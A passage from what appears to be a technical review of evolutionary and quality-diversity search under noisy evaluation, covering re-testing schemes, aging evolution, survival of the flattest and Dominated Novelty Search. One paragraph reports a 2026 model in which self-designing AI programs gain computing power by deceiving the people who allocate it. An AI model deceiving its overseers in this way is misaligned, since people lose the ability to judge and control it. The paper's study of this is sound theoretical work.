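| Deep-Grid | 1 | 32 | Any newcomer, once the cell is full | None |
| Whole-archive re-testing | 2 | 2 | A higher average, or its own re-tests | All, every generation |
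| Extract-ME | 2 | 8 | A higher average, or its own re-tests | A quarter of all tests |

#### Fixed repeated sampling

The simplest remedy is to test each new solution many times and record its average score. Averaging *N* tests divides the typical error by √*N*. With 32 tests each, the highest score among 100 equally good candidates is too high by only 0.44 of the original standard deviation, and the better challenger from the first example wins 99.9% of the time. However, a budget of 1,024 tests then covers only 32 new solutions instead of 1,024.

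In Flageat and Cully's experiments, fixed sampling was often a poor use of the budget. It did worse than plain MAP-Elites with 256 tests per generation, and no better on the six-legged robot and Ant. Its archives on those two tasks also covered less of the descriptor space.

Flageat and Cully's explanation is that requiring solutions to be reliable before they enter the archive can eliminate stepping stones. For example, a robot using a certain gait might reach unexplored territory in one test out of four and fall near the start in the other three. Plain MAP-Elites has a one-in-four chance of storing that gait in a distant cell, where it may produce offspring that fall less often. If the algorithm instead averages 32 tests, the gait's position comes out only about a quarter of the way there. It then competes with steady gaits in a nearer cell and will probably lose before it can produce a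 steadier version.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't distinguish it from the simpler one that trying far fewer solutions worsened the results. Flageat and Cully conclude that it seems better to admit diverse solutions and reassess them later.

#### Adaptive sampling with drifting elites

Adaptive sampling concentrates tests on solutions competing for a cell. In Justesen and colleagues' version, a newcomer can displace an incumbent only if it has a higher average after the same number of tests. If the newcomer falls behind, the search normally discards it and tests the incumbent once more. A lucky incumbent therefore gets another test each time it beats a challenger, which tends to bring its average closer to its true value.

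These re-tests can show that an incumbent belongs in another cell. The algorithm then moves it there, and keeps the ten best solutions in every cell so that a runner-up can take its place.

Drifting, which lets solutions move between cells, can be essential when descriptors are noisy. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, found that adaptive sampling without drifting did worse than plain MAP-Elites. It corrected the scores but left good solutions in the wrong cells, where they persisted longer because the extra testing prevented lucky newcomers from displacing them.

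One drawback is that the algorithm is slow because it can't run all its tests at once. The number of tests a newcomer needs depends on where its earlier tests landed and how often the search has tested the incumbent there. Another drawback is that incumbents in rarely visited cells get few re-tests, because only a challenge triggers one.

Justesen and colleagues found that adaptive sampling achieved higher total quality than averaging a fixed number of tests (1, 10 or 100) when only the scores were noisy. On a two-legged walking task, averaging 10 tests did better, but they ran each method only once.

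#### Deep-Grid's random replacement

Deep-Grid makes every stored solution replaceable instead of re-testing solutions. In the original 2020 experiments, each cell had room for 50 solutions, and every newcomer entered its cell regardless of score. Once the cell was full, each newcomer replaced a random member, so a solution stayed for 50 further arrivals on average.

Scores affect only parent selection. The search picks a random cell, then chooses one of its members with probability proportional to that member's score. A lucky solution becomes a parent more often while it remains in the cell, but the search evaluates its offspring separately. Flageat and Cully expect a correctly placed solution to have more offspring in its own cell than a misplaced one. High-scoring solutions also become parents more often, so near-copies of good, correctly placed solutions should gradually fill the cell.

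Under this rule, a solution's lineage persists if enough of its descendants land in the same cell, which is not the same as the solution being reliable. If two solutions are equally reliable, the lineage of the one with less varied offspring may hold the cell more easily. Deep-Grid could therefore reduce the advantage of luck but introduce a bias against evolvability.

Flageat and Cully compared Deep-Grid with plain MAP-Elites, adaptive sampling and testing each newcomer 50 times. The three tasks were a mathematical function, a robot arm and a six-legged robot. Fewer than 20% of MAP-Elites's incumbents were in the correct cell, compared with about 80% for Deep-Grid. Deep-Grid had the best correct placement, coverage and total quality on all three tasks, and needed fewer tests than the sampling methods.

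Deep-Grid is as likely to remove an excellent solution as a poor one, so it can have difficulty settling on the best ones. It also has trouble when descriptor noise is large relative to cell size, because even a steady solution's offspring may then appear to land in other cells. The version in Flageat and colleagues' 2025 comparison keeps the newest arrivals instead of removing solutions at random, which effectively gives solutions an age limit.

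#### Re-testing the whole archive

Flageat and Cully's Archive-sampling empties the archive at every generation, tests each solution again, and puts it back according to its running average score. In the first example, one re-test reduces the expected overestimate of the lucky incumbent's score from 2.5 standard deviations to about 1.25, which raises the better challenger's chance of replacing it from 6.6% to about 41%.

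Re-testing only the incumbents makes it easier for lucky newcomers to enter. After one re-test of the incumbent, an equally good challenger's chance of winning on a single test rises from 0.6% to about 13%. That chance approaches 50% as the incumbent's average settles at its true value. Flageat and Cully's second method, Parallel-Adaptive-sampling, addresses this by giving each newcomer as many tests as the median incumbent has had. It achieved slightly higher corrected QD-scores but took longer.

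These two methods did better than all the others on Ant, the hardest of the four tasks. But the number of re-tests grows with the archive. An archive with 1,024 cells and two solutions in each can need 2,048 re-tests per generation before the search tries anything new. The 2025 comparison allowed only 1,024 tests per generation, so Flageat and colleagues could not run Archive-sampling on the six-legged robot or Ant.

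#### Extract-ME's re-testing budget

Extract-ME limits the retesting of incumbents to a quarter of each generation's tests. In a generation of 128 tests, 32 go to incumbents and 96 to newcomers. The search takes the chosen incumbents out of the archive, tests them again, and adds the results to their records. The incumbents then compete for places under the same rules as the newcomers.

The algorithm chooses these incumbents at random, favouring those ranked near the top of their cells. Unlike adaptive sampling, it can therefore detect a lucky incumbent even if no challenger ever reaches its cell.

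Flageat and colleagues compared Extract-ME with plain MAP-Elites and the other four methods, running each 10 times per task wherever the budget allowed. Extract-ME matched the best method on every task and beat all the others on Ant, while plain MAP-Elites was consistently among the worst. Adaptive sampling did well on the robot arm, but on harder tasks it used so much of its budget on re-tests that it explored too little.

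In a second experiment, they added the same re-testing scheme to PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses reinforcement learning to improve robot controllers. Each generation tested 96 new solutions instead of 128 and re-tested incumbents more often. The corrected QD-score improved on all three tasks, with no increase in the total number of tests.

The experiments didn't measure consistency, so they don't show how far Extract-ME reduces the advantage of erratic solutions. More accurate averages may not be enough if a designer values consistency for its own sake. For example, a robot may fall more often with a fast gait than with a slow one. Some related methods let the designer include consistency in the ranking. Re-testing also can't correct an error that repeats on every test.

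*Extract-QD Framework* has influenced work outside robotics. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) uses periodic re-testing to evolve prompts for language models whose answers vary between runs. The prompts are stored as lists of numbers.

### Re-testing when the environment changes

A score can be accurate when the archive records it and become wrong later. If a machine wears out or the wind changes, a solution suited to the old conditions may keep its cell because new solutions still have to beat its old score.

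In *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024) looked for ways to keep an archive up to date without re-testing everything. Their method re-tests a few incumbents to detect a change. If any result differs from the record, it re-tests the incumbents in cells where newcomers are about to land. They compared two ways of choosing the first few incumbents: favouring those that had gone longest without a test, or checking those that faced a newcomer.

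They tried both versions on a mathematical function whose best point moved and on a simulated lunar lander in changing wind. Conditions changed every 10 iterations. For MAP-Elites with its usual parent selection, the table shows the average share of incumbents that would keep a place if the archive were rebuilt with current scores and descriptors.

| Re-testing rule | Moving function | Lunar lander |
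|---|---:|---:|
| No re-testing | 73% | 59% |
| Check incumbents facing a newcomer | 80% | 63% |
| Check incumbents with the oldest tests | 87% | 74% |
| Re-test the whole archive after a change | 99% | 99% |

Re-testing the oldest results worked better than re-testing an incumbent only when a newcomer landed in its cell. Gallotta and colleagues suggest that this is because many newcomers landed in empty cells, where there was no incumbent to re-test for a change.

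On the moving function, re-testing the whole archive after a change took an average of 1,941 tests to bring the share in the table to at least 75%. Checking the oldest results first took 315 and reached that level almost as often. On the lunar lander, checking the oldest results first reached 75% after 47% of changes, compared with 99% for full re-testing.

Gallotta and colleagues assume that tests are free of noise, so their method treats any difference between two results as a change in the environment. On a noisy task, it would constantly raise false alarms. They suggest allowing a margin of error or keeping several solutions in each cell, as Deep-Grid does. Because old conditions may return and make an outdated score correct again, they also propose storing older solutions so that the search can reintroduce them.

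## Removing the oldest moves selection to the lineage

Re-testing can correct an incumbent's lucky score, but it uses tests that could go to new solutions. A simpler rule removes every solution after a fixed time, however well it scored. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used this rule to design neural networks that classify images, and called the method aging evolution. A network with a lucky score has only a short time to reproduce. Its design can still last for the whole search if descendants keep inheriting it, so persistence depends on traits that parents pass on.

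### How aging evolution works

A design in this search specifies which operations a network applies to an image and how they connect. The search scores a design by training a network from scratch and measuring its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. Training is partly random, so the same design can score differently each time it is trained.

The search starts with 100 trained networks of random design and then repeats these steps:

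1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population, allowing repeats.
2. Make the most accurate of them the parent.
3. Copy the parent's design with one random change to an operation or a connection. In 5% of cases, leave the design as it is.
4. Train the child from scratch, score it, and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network.

After training 20,000 networks, the search returns the most accurate one from a separate record of all the networks it has trained. That record can still contain lucky scores. The search uses small networks because they train faster, so Real and colleagues then enlarged the best 20 designs from each experiment and retrained them to get accurate, full-size networks.

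The more common version of this algorithm differs only in the last step, where it removes the least accurate of the 25 networks drawn. In both versions, the top-scoring network is among the 25 draws, and so becomes the parent, about 22% of the time. Under aging evolution, it stays for 100 rounds and has about 22 children. Under the more common rule, it is almost impossible to remove until another network outscores it. A lucky network that took the lead at the start and was never outscored would be the parent of about 4,400 of the 20,000 networks.

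Aging evolution admits every child and keeps every member for the same length of time, so in the sum from the first section, only the chance of becoming a parent still depends on the score.

### Aging against removing the worst

Real and colleagues compared the two removal rules in five settings that combined different image sets and design spaces, using small networks and grey-scale images to reduce computation. Aging evolution reached significantly higher average accuracy in four of them. The exception was a grey-scale version of ImageNet, where the runs were extremely short. In the two settings with larger design spaces, every run with aging beat every run without it. At full scale, the single run with aging also did better than the two without it.

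Aging evolution also produced AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved design to outperform hand-made ones on ImageNet. Its accuracy of 83.9% was a record at the time, but that version had more than five times as many parameters as the one that scored 82.8%. The best design from reinforcement learning scored 82.7% at a size similar to the smaller version's, so the record is little evidence of the removal rule's effect.

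Real and colleagues suggest two reasons why aging might help, and describe both as speculation. Constant turnover may keep the population diverse, because no lucky network can go on producing children indefinitely. Aging also means that a design can outlast its first network only through inheritance, and each new network has to be trained afresh. If the first network's accuracy was 2.5 standard deviations too high, a child with the same design gets a new error that averages zero, so a design that scored well only once soon disappears.

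They tested whether this was plausible on a problem where noise was the only difficulty. Solutions were strings of zeros and ones, and the score was the share of zeros plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, about the same as the noise in network training. Each search tested 10,000 strings. With the best settings for each rule, the two did about equally well on short strings, and aging did significantly better on long ones. Length matters because changing one digit in a string of 100 changes the true score by 0.01, as much as a typical error, while in a string of 1,000 it changes the score by only 0.001. The result supports the idea that aging helps with noise, but it can't separate the effect of fresh scores from that of greater diversity.

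### What replaces the long-lived individual

Aging evolution removes one form of persistence pressure, because every network stays in the population for the same length of time. But a design can still last longer than another of equal true value if its descendants win more tournaments.

A design with erratic results can persist through its lineage. As in MAP-Elites, it is more likely than a steady design to get an exceptionally high score, which here wins tournaments. Each lucky network is removed after 100 rounds, and its children are trained afresh, so they don't inherit its score. But they do inherit the wide spread of results and get lucky about as often, so the design keeps its advantage.

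Training speed may be another such trait. Designers may welcome it, but the accuracy score did not measure it. The search ran on hundreds of processors and did not wait for slow networks to finish, so a design that trained quickly could reproduce sooner. Real and colleagues suggest this may explain why their evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning at similar accuracy, though they did not test it.

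How well a design withstands mutation also matters. Even a network that ranks first throughout its stay has only about 22 children, and on average about one of them keeps the design unchanged. A lineage therefore continues mostly through altered copies, which also have to work.

### Survival of the flattest

Biologists often picture reproductive success as a landscape in which similar genotypes lie close together and more successful ones stand higher. Most mutations on a narrow peak sharply reduce reproductive success, while many mutants on a lower but flatter peak do almost as well as their parent. When mutations are common, the population on the flatter peak can grow faster, an effect known as survival of the flattest.

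Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain it with two types of organism whose mutants either work perfectly or die. One in ten mutants of type A survives, compared with one in five for type B, but A reproduces 1.5 times as fast. The growth rate of each type is its reproduction rate multiplied by the share of its offspring that are viable. Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate*, write this as

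growth rate = *f* × (1 − *m*(1 − *r*))

where *f* is the reproduction rate, *m* the chance that an offspring carries a mutation, and *r* the share of mutants that work. With B's reproduction rate set to 1, the two types compare as follows:

| Offspring with a mutation | Growth rate of A (fast, fragile) | Growth rate of B (slow, robust) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
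| 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

B wins when more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation. At 100%, the ratio of B to A grows by a third every generation, or 18-fold in ten generations. When the difference in speed is smaller, far less mutation is enough to reverse the outcome. In another of Wilke and Adami's examples, A is only 10% faster and its mutations are twice as likely to be lethal (40% against 20%). B wins there when genomes have more than 0.48 mutations on average.

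Robustness can also spread when there is nothing fitter to find. In *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks*, Wilke simulated 10,000 strings that either reproduced at one fixed rate or died. The population still moved, sometimes in sudden jumps, to groups of strings that had more viable neighbours. This is pure persistence pressure, because viable strings differed only in whether their mutants survived.

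The best-known experiment used digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, took 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each for 1,000 generations. Both populations had identical environments, but one had 0.5 mutations per genome per copy and the other had 2. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organism from the low-mutation population ended up copying itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. In two pairs it was more than ten times as fast.

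Wilke, Wang and colleagues then made the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster one won at low rates in every pair, and the slower one won at high rates.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the contests and confirmed the main result, but found that the crossover depended on the starting conditions. The original experiment had used the same random starting priorities in every contest between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities for each contest, one pair showed no clear pattern, and the average crossover rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome, so the effect can require a high mutation rate.

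There is some evidence of the same effect in neural networks. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes an experiment with networks that copy themselves, in which lethal mutations became rarer over time while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common.

Aging evolution changes 95% of the designs it copies, so the conditions for survival of the flattest may be present. But its tournaments give slightly more accurate designs a large advantage, which favours high peaks. Real and colleagues did not report how often mutants of their surviving designs worked, so it is still unclear whether aging evolution favoured flat peaks.

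A MAP-Elites incumbent can keep its place even if all its mutants fail. If scores are exact, it stays until a better solution reaches its cell, and the search keeps choosing it as a parent. It may outlast a robust incumbent with the same score, because offspring tend to land near their parents, and those of a solution on a narrow peak are unlikely to beat it. Under aging evolution, the same fragile solution would be gone after 100 rounds, and only its few unchanged copies could continue the lineage.

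### When programs design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what evolution would look like if AI systems designed the next generation of AI systems. Harris starts from survival of the flattest in biology, where a mutation is about as likely as its reverse. For a bell-shaped peak of height *f*ₘₐₓ in a landscape with *d* dimensions, the long-run growth rate is

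*f*ₘₐₓ × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(*d*/2)

where ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. In ten dimensions, a population on a peak with ν = 1 grows at only 0.8% of the rate at the summit. On a peak about three times as wide, where ν = 0.1, the figure is 21%. The wider peak therefore wins even if the narrow one is 25 times as high. Harris cites *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* as experimental support, although Comas and colleagues doubted that RNA viruses mutate fast enough for the effect to matter.

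Harris does not apply this formula to AI, because a program that designs its successor makes large, directed changes, and later generations are very unlikely to return to an earlier program. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree, in which each program has fixed probabilities of proposing particular successors. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness.

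The idea that a program's own fitness does not determine its long-run success does carry over. Harris measures this success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over the long run. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. The second lineage is larger from the third generation onwards, and after ten generations it has a size of 512, compared with 3 for the first.

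Without further assumptions, fitness in this model can fall all the way to zero. Harris proves two results that rule this out:

- **Preservation:** If every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself or fitter, the population's long-run growth rate is at least η times the highest fitness within reach.
- **Locking:** If every program has at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself, and if fitness has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness within reach. Locked copies also take over the population.

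Aging evolution's unchanged copies resemble the first condition, with η = 0.05. These copies are not locked, because most of their children carry a change. The comparison is approximate because a network's success in a tournament depends on its competitors and its score is noisy, whereas each of Harris's programs has a fixed fitness.

A program can have high fitness without being valuable to the designer. Harris considers a case where people allocate computing power partly on their own judgement, so a program can gain fitness by deceiving them. If programs inherit deception and real capability independently, the locking condition drives both to their maximum. An age limit would not prevent this, because the descendants inherit the deception.

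The model does not let programs communicate, combine their code, or change how they design successors in response to other programs or people. Its results therefore show what follows from inheritance and the allocation of computing power alone. Harris presents the conclusions for AI as provisional.

### Protecting the young instead of removing the old

An age limit works well in a population whose members can easily replace one another, but it could do a lot of damage in a MAP-Elites grid. The rarely visited cell from the earlier example receives a challenger about once every 10,000 iterations. If the archive removed every solution after 4,000 iterations, that cell would be empty about 70% of the time. POET limits the harm by applying its age rule to obstacle courses, removing old ones to make room for new ones.

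Another option is to let old solutions stay but stop them from competing with new ones. The Age-Layered Population Structure (*ALPS*; Hornby, 2006) divides a population into layers by age and restricts competition and breeding between them. It regularly replaces the youngest layer with random solutions. A new solution can therefore improve for a while before it competes with solutions that have had much longer to improve.

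In Hornby's method, age means how long a solution's genetic material has been evolving. A child's age is one more than that of its oldest parent. A lineage therefore can't become young again by reproducing, as it can in aging evolution, where every child starts at zero and a design can last indefinitely through a series of short-lived copies.

Real and colleagues point out that the layers require choosing how many to use and the age gap between them, while aging evolution needs neither setting. The layers also don't correct an old solution's lucky score, so it can still hold back competitors in its own layer, but it can't eliminate a new lineage when that lineage first appears.

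## What enters an archive differs from what stays: Dominated Novelty Search

At each update, Dominated Novelty Search (DNS) ranks all stored solutions and newcomers together and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to the archive's capacity. It has no age limit and, unlike MAP-Elites, no cells. A solution that enters the archive must rank high enough again at every later update to stay. Because admission doesn't guarantee even a short stay, DNS is well suited to measuring admission and retention separately.

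### How the ranking works

Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) designed Dominated Novelty Search for tasks that suit a grid badly. A designer has to set a grid's limits in advance, and some of its cells may represent behaviour that no solution can produce. For example, if the descriptor is how often each foot of a two-legged robot touches the ground, a cell may represent walking with both feet always in the air, which no working gait can do. Such cells stay empty for the whole run, so the archive holds fewer solutions than it has room for.

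DNS instead gives each solution a competition score, which is higher the further the solution lies from better ones. In the version that Calamita and colleagues studied, the competition score of solution *i* is

*cᵢ* = (1/|*Nᵢ*|) × Σⱼ ‖*dᵢ* − *dⱼ*‖, summed over every *j* in *Nᵢ*

where *d* is a solution's descriptor and *Nᵢ* contains the three nearest solutions that score at least as high as *i* on the task. If only one or two solutions score that high, the average covers just those. If there are none, *cᵢ* is infinite.

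Suppose the descriptor is a single number from 0 to 100, the archive has room for five solutions, and a sixth, F, has just arrived. The table ranks all six.

| Solution | Descriptor | Task score | Distances that count | Competition score |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| A | 50 | 10 | None | ∞ |
| C | 80 | 8 | 30, 60 | 45.0 |
| F (new) | 0 | 1 | 20, 30, 50 | 33.3 |
| B | 20 | 9 | 30 | 30.0 |
| D | 30 | 7 | 10, 20, 50 | 26.7 |
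| E | 60 | 6 | 10, 20, 30 | 20.0 |

E loses its place, although F has a much lower task score and lies 60 units away. F didn't change E's competition score, but it ranked above E and the archive had one place too few. In MAP-Elites, if each of these solutions had its own cell, F would have filled an empty cell and E would have stayed.

A newcomer can also lower a solution's rank. If F had landed at 22 with a task score of 9.5, D's competition score would have fallen from 26.7 to 12.7, and D would have left the archive instead of E.

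In DNS, two solutions with the same task score can last for very different lengths of time, because one has better solutions close by and the other does not. A rarely visited MAP-Elites cell gives similar protection, but it does so because few challengers arrive, whereas protection in DNS depends on where the stored solutions lie. In both cases, the protection counts as persistence pressure only if the designer doesn't value the extra variety.

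The formula can also remove the second-best solution. Only one solution outscores it, so its place depends entirely on its distance from that solution. Suppose a lucky test gives E a recorded score of 11 instead of 6. E's competition score becomes infinite, and A's falls to 10, the lowest in the pool. E then stays, and A is removed even though it is really the best solution.

Ties in task score also matter. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' original formula counts only solutions with strictly higher task scores, so identical copies of the best solution would all have infinite competition scores and keep their places. The version above also counts equal scores, so two identical copies would each have the other as a neighbour at distance zero. Both would then rank at the bottom, and a single update could remove them together. Exact copies are unlikely when solutions are long lists of real numbers,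 but they could be common in an archive of short programs.

To compare DNS with MAP-Elites, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues placed each method's solutions in a separate grid with randomly positioned cells and calculated QD-score and coverage. DNS did significantly better on the two-legged Walker and on a four-legged Ant surrounded by obstacles. The two methods performed about equally on an Ant in open space, where the robot can reach every part of the grid. DNS also beat MAP-Elites in a maze where the descriptor recorded a robot's position at up to 1,000 points along its path. Changing the number of neighbours in the formula made no significant difference.

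### Which offspring enter and which stay

Calamita and colleagues asked whether anything about a parent before it reproduces predicts how well its offspring will do. They used the Walker, an Ant in open space, and a simulated arm with 128 joints. The arm scored higher the more alike its joint angles were, and its descriptor was the position of its hand.

Their archives held 256, 1,024 or 4,096 solutions. Each run lasted 10,000 generations of 256 offspring, and they did 5 or 10 runs for each task and capacity. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe breeding from solutions with above-median competition scores, but in these runs every member had the same chance of becoming a parent. An offspring counted as admitted if it was in the archive right after it was created, and as retained if it was still there 1,000 generations later.

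The study measured each trait's predictive power by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen parent whose offspring succeeded has a higher value of the trait than a randomly chosen parent whose offspring failed, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the trait does not predict the outcome, and an AUC below 0.5 means that parents whose offspring succeeded tend to have lower values of the trait.

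The clearest predictor was lineage depth, the number of reproductive steps back to a founder. Shallow parents did better on admission and deep parents did better on retention in all three tasks at a capacity of 1,024. Several other traits also reversed direction between admission and retention. The directions were the same when Calamita and colleagues measured retention after 100 generations.

Retention for 1,000 generations is a demanding standard, because most offspring that enter the archive leave sooner. About 13% of offspring entered the archive on the arm, 10% on the Ant and 4% on the Walker. At 10%, about 26 offspring enter each generation, and a full archive has to remove 26 members to make room. The average stay is the archive's capacity divided by 26, which is about 10 generations for 256 places, 40 for 1,024 and 160 for 4,096.

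Depth predicted retention better in larger archives, where turnover was slower. On the Ant, the AUC's distance from 0.5 roughly doubled, from 0.097 at the smallest capacity to 0.198 at the largest. This means that in the largest archive, the parent of a retained offspring had a deeper lineage than the parent of a discarded one in about 70% of comparisons.

In the Ant archives, the association was strongest where lineage depth varied least. The middle half of members spanned about 94 steps of depth at the smallest capacity and only 16 at the largest. The weaker association under fast turnover therefore can't be explained by members having ancestries too similar for the AUC to detect a difference. Whether slow turnover caused the stronger association is still uncertain, because a larger archive also changes how crowded descriptor space is and how much of it the search can cover.

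Timing could explain the reversal between admission and retention. Lineages get deeper as a run goes on. If the archive also becomes harder to enter and more stable, late offspring will be less likely to get in but more likely to stay once they do. Each AUC covers a whole run, so it mixes early and late offspring.

This effect can be strong. Suppose 1,000 early offspring have parents of depth 10, and 200 of them enter the archive but only 2 last. Another 1,000 late offspring have parents of depth 100, and 50 enter and 10 last. The AUC for parent depth is then 0.33 for admission and 0.67 for retention, even though depth made no difference within either group. Comparing only offspring born in the same generation would remove the problem.

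### Why a predictor of survival can fail as a selection rule

If deep parents have longer-lasting offspring, choosing such parents more often might improve a search. Calamita and colleagues tested this on the Ant by ranking the archive's members on a trait and favouring those near the top. A setting τ controlled the strength of the bias, and the top-ranked member was exp(1/τ) times as likely to become a parent as the bottom-ranked one. At τ = 2, the top tenth of the archive supplies about 12% of parents, compared with 10% under uniform selection. The share rises to 21% at τ = 0.5 and 63% at τ = 0.1.

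The table shows the results for lineage depth after 10,000 generations in an archive with 1,024 places.

| Parent selection | QD-score (millions) | Difference from uniform |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 3.156 | – |
| Favour deep lineages (τ = 0.5) | 3.130 | −0.8% |
| Favour them weakly (τ = 2) | 3.112 | −1.4% |
| Favour shallow lineages | 3.125 | −1.0% |

All these differences were within the normal variation between runs. Coverage was about 77% under uniform selection, so a better rule could still have raised it.

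Another experiment favoured parents with high task scores. Task score predicted retention weakly in the smallest Ant archives, where its AUC was only 0.027 from 0.5, and better in the largest, where the difference was 0.138. The bias did not help even in large archives, which counts against weak prediction as the reason it fails in small ones. A moderate bias (τ = 0.5) did about as well as uniform selection at both capacities tested. A strong one (τ = 0.1) cut the QD-score by 43.6% with 1,024 places and by 64.4% with 4,096. Coverage fell from almost 100% to 52%, while the best task score hardly changed.

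A trait can predict survival without being worth selecting in several ways, one of which is that it doesn't cause survival. If depth predicts retention only because deep lineages are common late in a run, picking a deep parent doesn't help its offspring survive, just as painting a ball green would not help it through Sober's sieve.

A factor that does cause offspring to survive may still not improve the search. The archive has a fixed number of places, so when some offspring stay longer, fewer places open for others. An offspring can also last for thousands of generations in a part of descriptor space that the archive already covers well, adding very little to the QD-score. A strong bias towards parents with high task scores also changes the archive that the prediction came from. Under uniform selection, these parents are scattered among many others, but if they supply most of the offspring,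 the search produces variations on a small part of what it has found.

These experiments don't settle whether depth causes retention, because they compared QD-score and coverage, not how long offspring stayed in the archive. They also used only one task, and the whole study used only one way of varying solutions. The study's results may not carry over to archives with other displacement rules, such as MAP-Elites.

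### Changing the survival rule

Calamita and colleagues also changed which solutions survive, but kept parent selection uniform. Their rule rewarded distance both from better solutions in the pool and from a record of solutions tested earlier. A weight λ set the balance between the two, with λ = 0 giving ordinary DNS. The table shows final QD-scores as a percentage of DNS's score, for archives with 1,024 places.

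| Task | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arm | 98.9% | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Ant | 97.0% | 94.2% | 78.5% |
| Walker | 95.8% | 94.6% | 60.9% |

The more a rule's ranking of solutions differed from DNS's, the more QD-score it lost. On the Ant and the Walker, the loss followed the fall in coverage almost exactly and had little to do with the best task score. (On the arm, QD-score and coverage were practically the same number, so the comparison says nothing there.)

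Calamita and colleagues conclude that DNS's ranking is hard to improve with small changes. But all these rules changed the ranking by adding a memory of past solutions, and a different kind of change might do better.

Faldor, Lange and Cully (2025), in *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, searched far more widely by replacing the formula with a small neural network that takes every solution's task score and descriptor and decides which solutions survive. They evolved the network on 22 mathematical test functions. One version was evolved to maximise the best task score multiplied by the average distance from better neighbours, the quantity DNS ranks by. It came close to DNS but did not match it.

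Another version was evolved only to raise the best task score. Across six robot tasks not used in its training, it scored significantly higher than DNS, but its lead over an ordinary evolutionary search was not significant. It also kept much more variety than the ordinary search, though it was never rewarded for variety. On a two-legged robot, its novelty was about 40% of MAP-Elites's, compared with less than 10% for the ordinary search. When Faldor and colleagues replaced the descriptors with random numbers, its advantage over the ordinary search disappeared. DNS may be hard to beat at filling an archive, but a designer who wants one excellent solution could use a rule that keeps different solutions.

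### Measuring survival against chance

Artificial life researchers, who simulate evolution on computers, faced a similar problem in the 1990s. They wanted to know whether a type of organism had lasted because it was well adapted or because it was lucky. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) counted the time steps for which each type existed. They called this count evolutionary activity and compared it with the counts from a second run without selection, called the neutral shadow.

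Bedau and colleagues' main example was Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate. Whenever an agent was born in Echo, a random member of the shadow population reproduced, and whenever one died, a random member of the shadow died. The shadow also had the same mutation rate, but how long a type lasted there did not depend on its merits. They plotted how common each age was in both runs and used the point where the curves crossed as a threshold. Above that threshold, a type was more likely to come from the real run than from the shadow.

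At very low and very high mutation rates, Echo looked the same as its shadow. Types lasted longer than expected by chance only when the mutation rate was intermediate, agents interacted often, and the tax on their resources was high enough.

The comparison has to fit the system, because the age that types reach by luck varies widely. Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, found that without selection, average age was inversely proportional to the mutation rate over much of the range, so types lasted about ten times as long when the rate was ten times lower. There is also more than one way to remove selection. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, shuffled each step's changes in population size among the species of a simulated ecology, so that every shadow species did about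 as well as the average one in the long run.

A shadow of a DNS archive would admit and remove as many solutions per generation as the real one, but choose them at random. With 1,024 places and 26 departures per generation, a member would have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of lasting 1,000 generations. Turnover may slow during a run, which would raise the odds, but luck alone is a very poor explanation for such a long stay.

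Exceeding the threshold still doesn't establish persistence pressure, because a shadow run removes every kind of selection at once. A solution that lasts because it is excellent exceeds the threshold just as easily as one that lasts because of a flaw in the rule. A narrower shadow run could swap the fates of solutions only when their true values are equal. If solutions with some trait, such as erratic scores, lasted longer in the real run than in the narrower shadow run, the difference would be persistence pressure in the sense used here.

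In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon identifies two further weaknesses. First, the shadow starts out like the real population but drifts away from it, so after a long run it no longer shows what random selection would do to the real one. Channon therefore reset the shadow to a copy of the real population at regular intervals, every 1,000 time steps in the experiments, and compared only what happened between resets. Second, average age can grow forever if a single type never disappears. In DNS, a solution with an unbeatable task score would have this effect, since nothing can remove it. Channon recommends using the median age instead.

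### Following descendants instead of individuals

Random selection can be difficult to add to an existing program. *The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, offers a simpler test called a persistence filter. It marks every member of a population at one moment, passes the marks to offspring, and checks which marks remain after a chosen number of generations. The filter counts a solution as persistent if its lineage survives, even if the solution itself does not.

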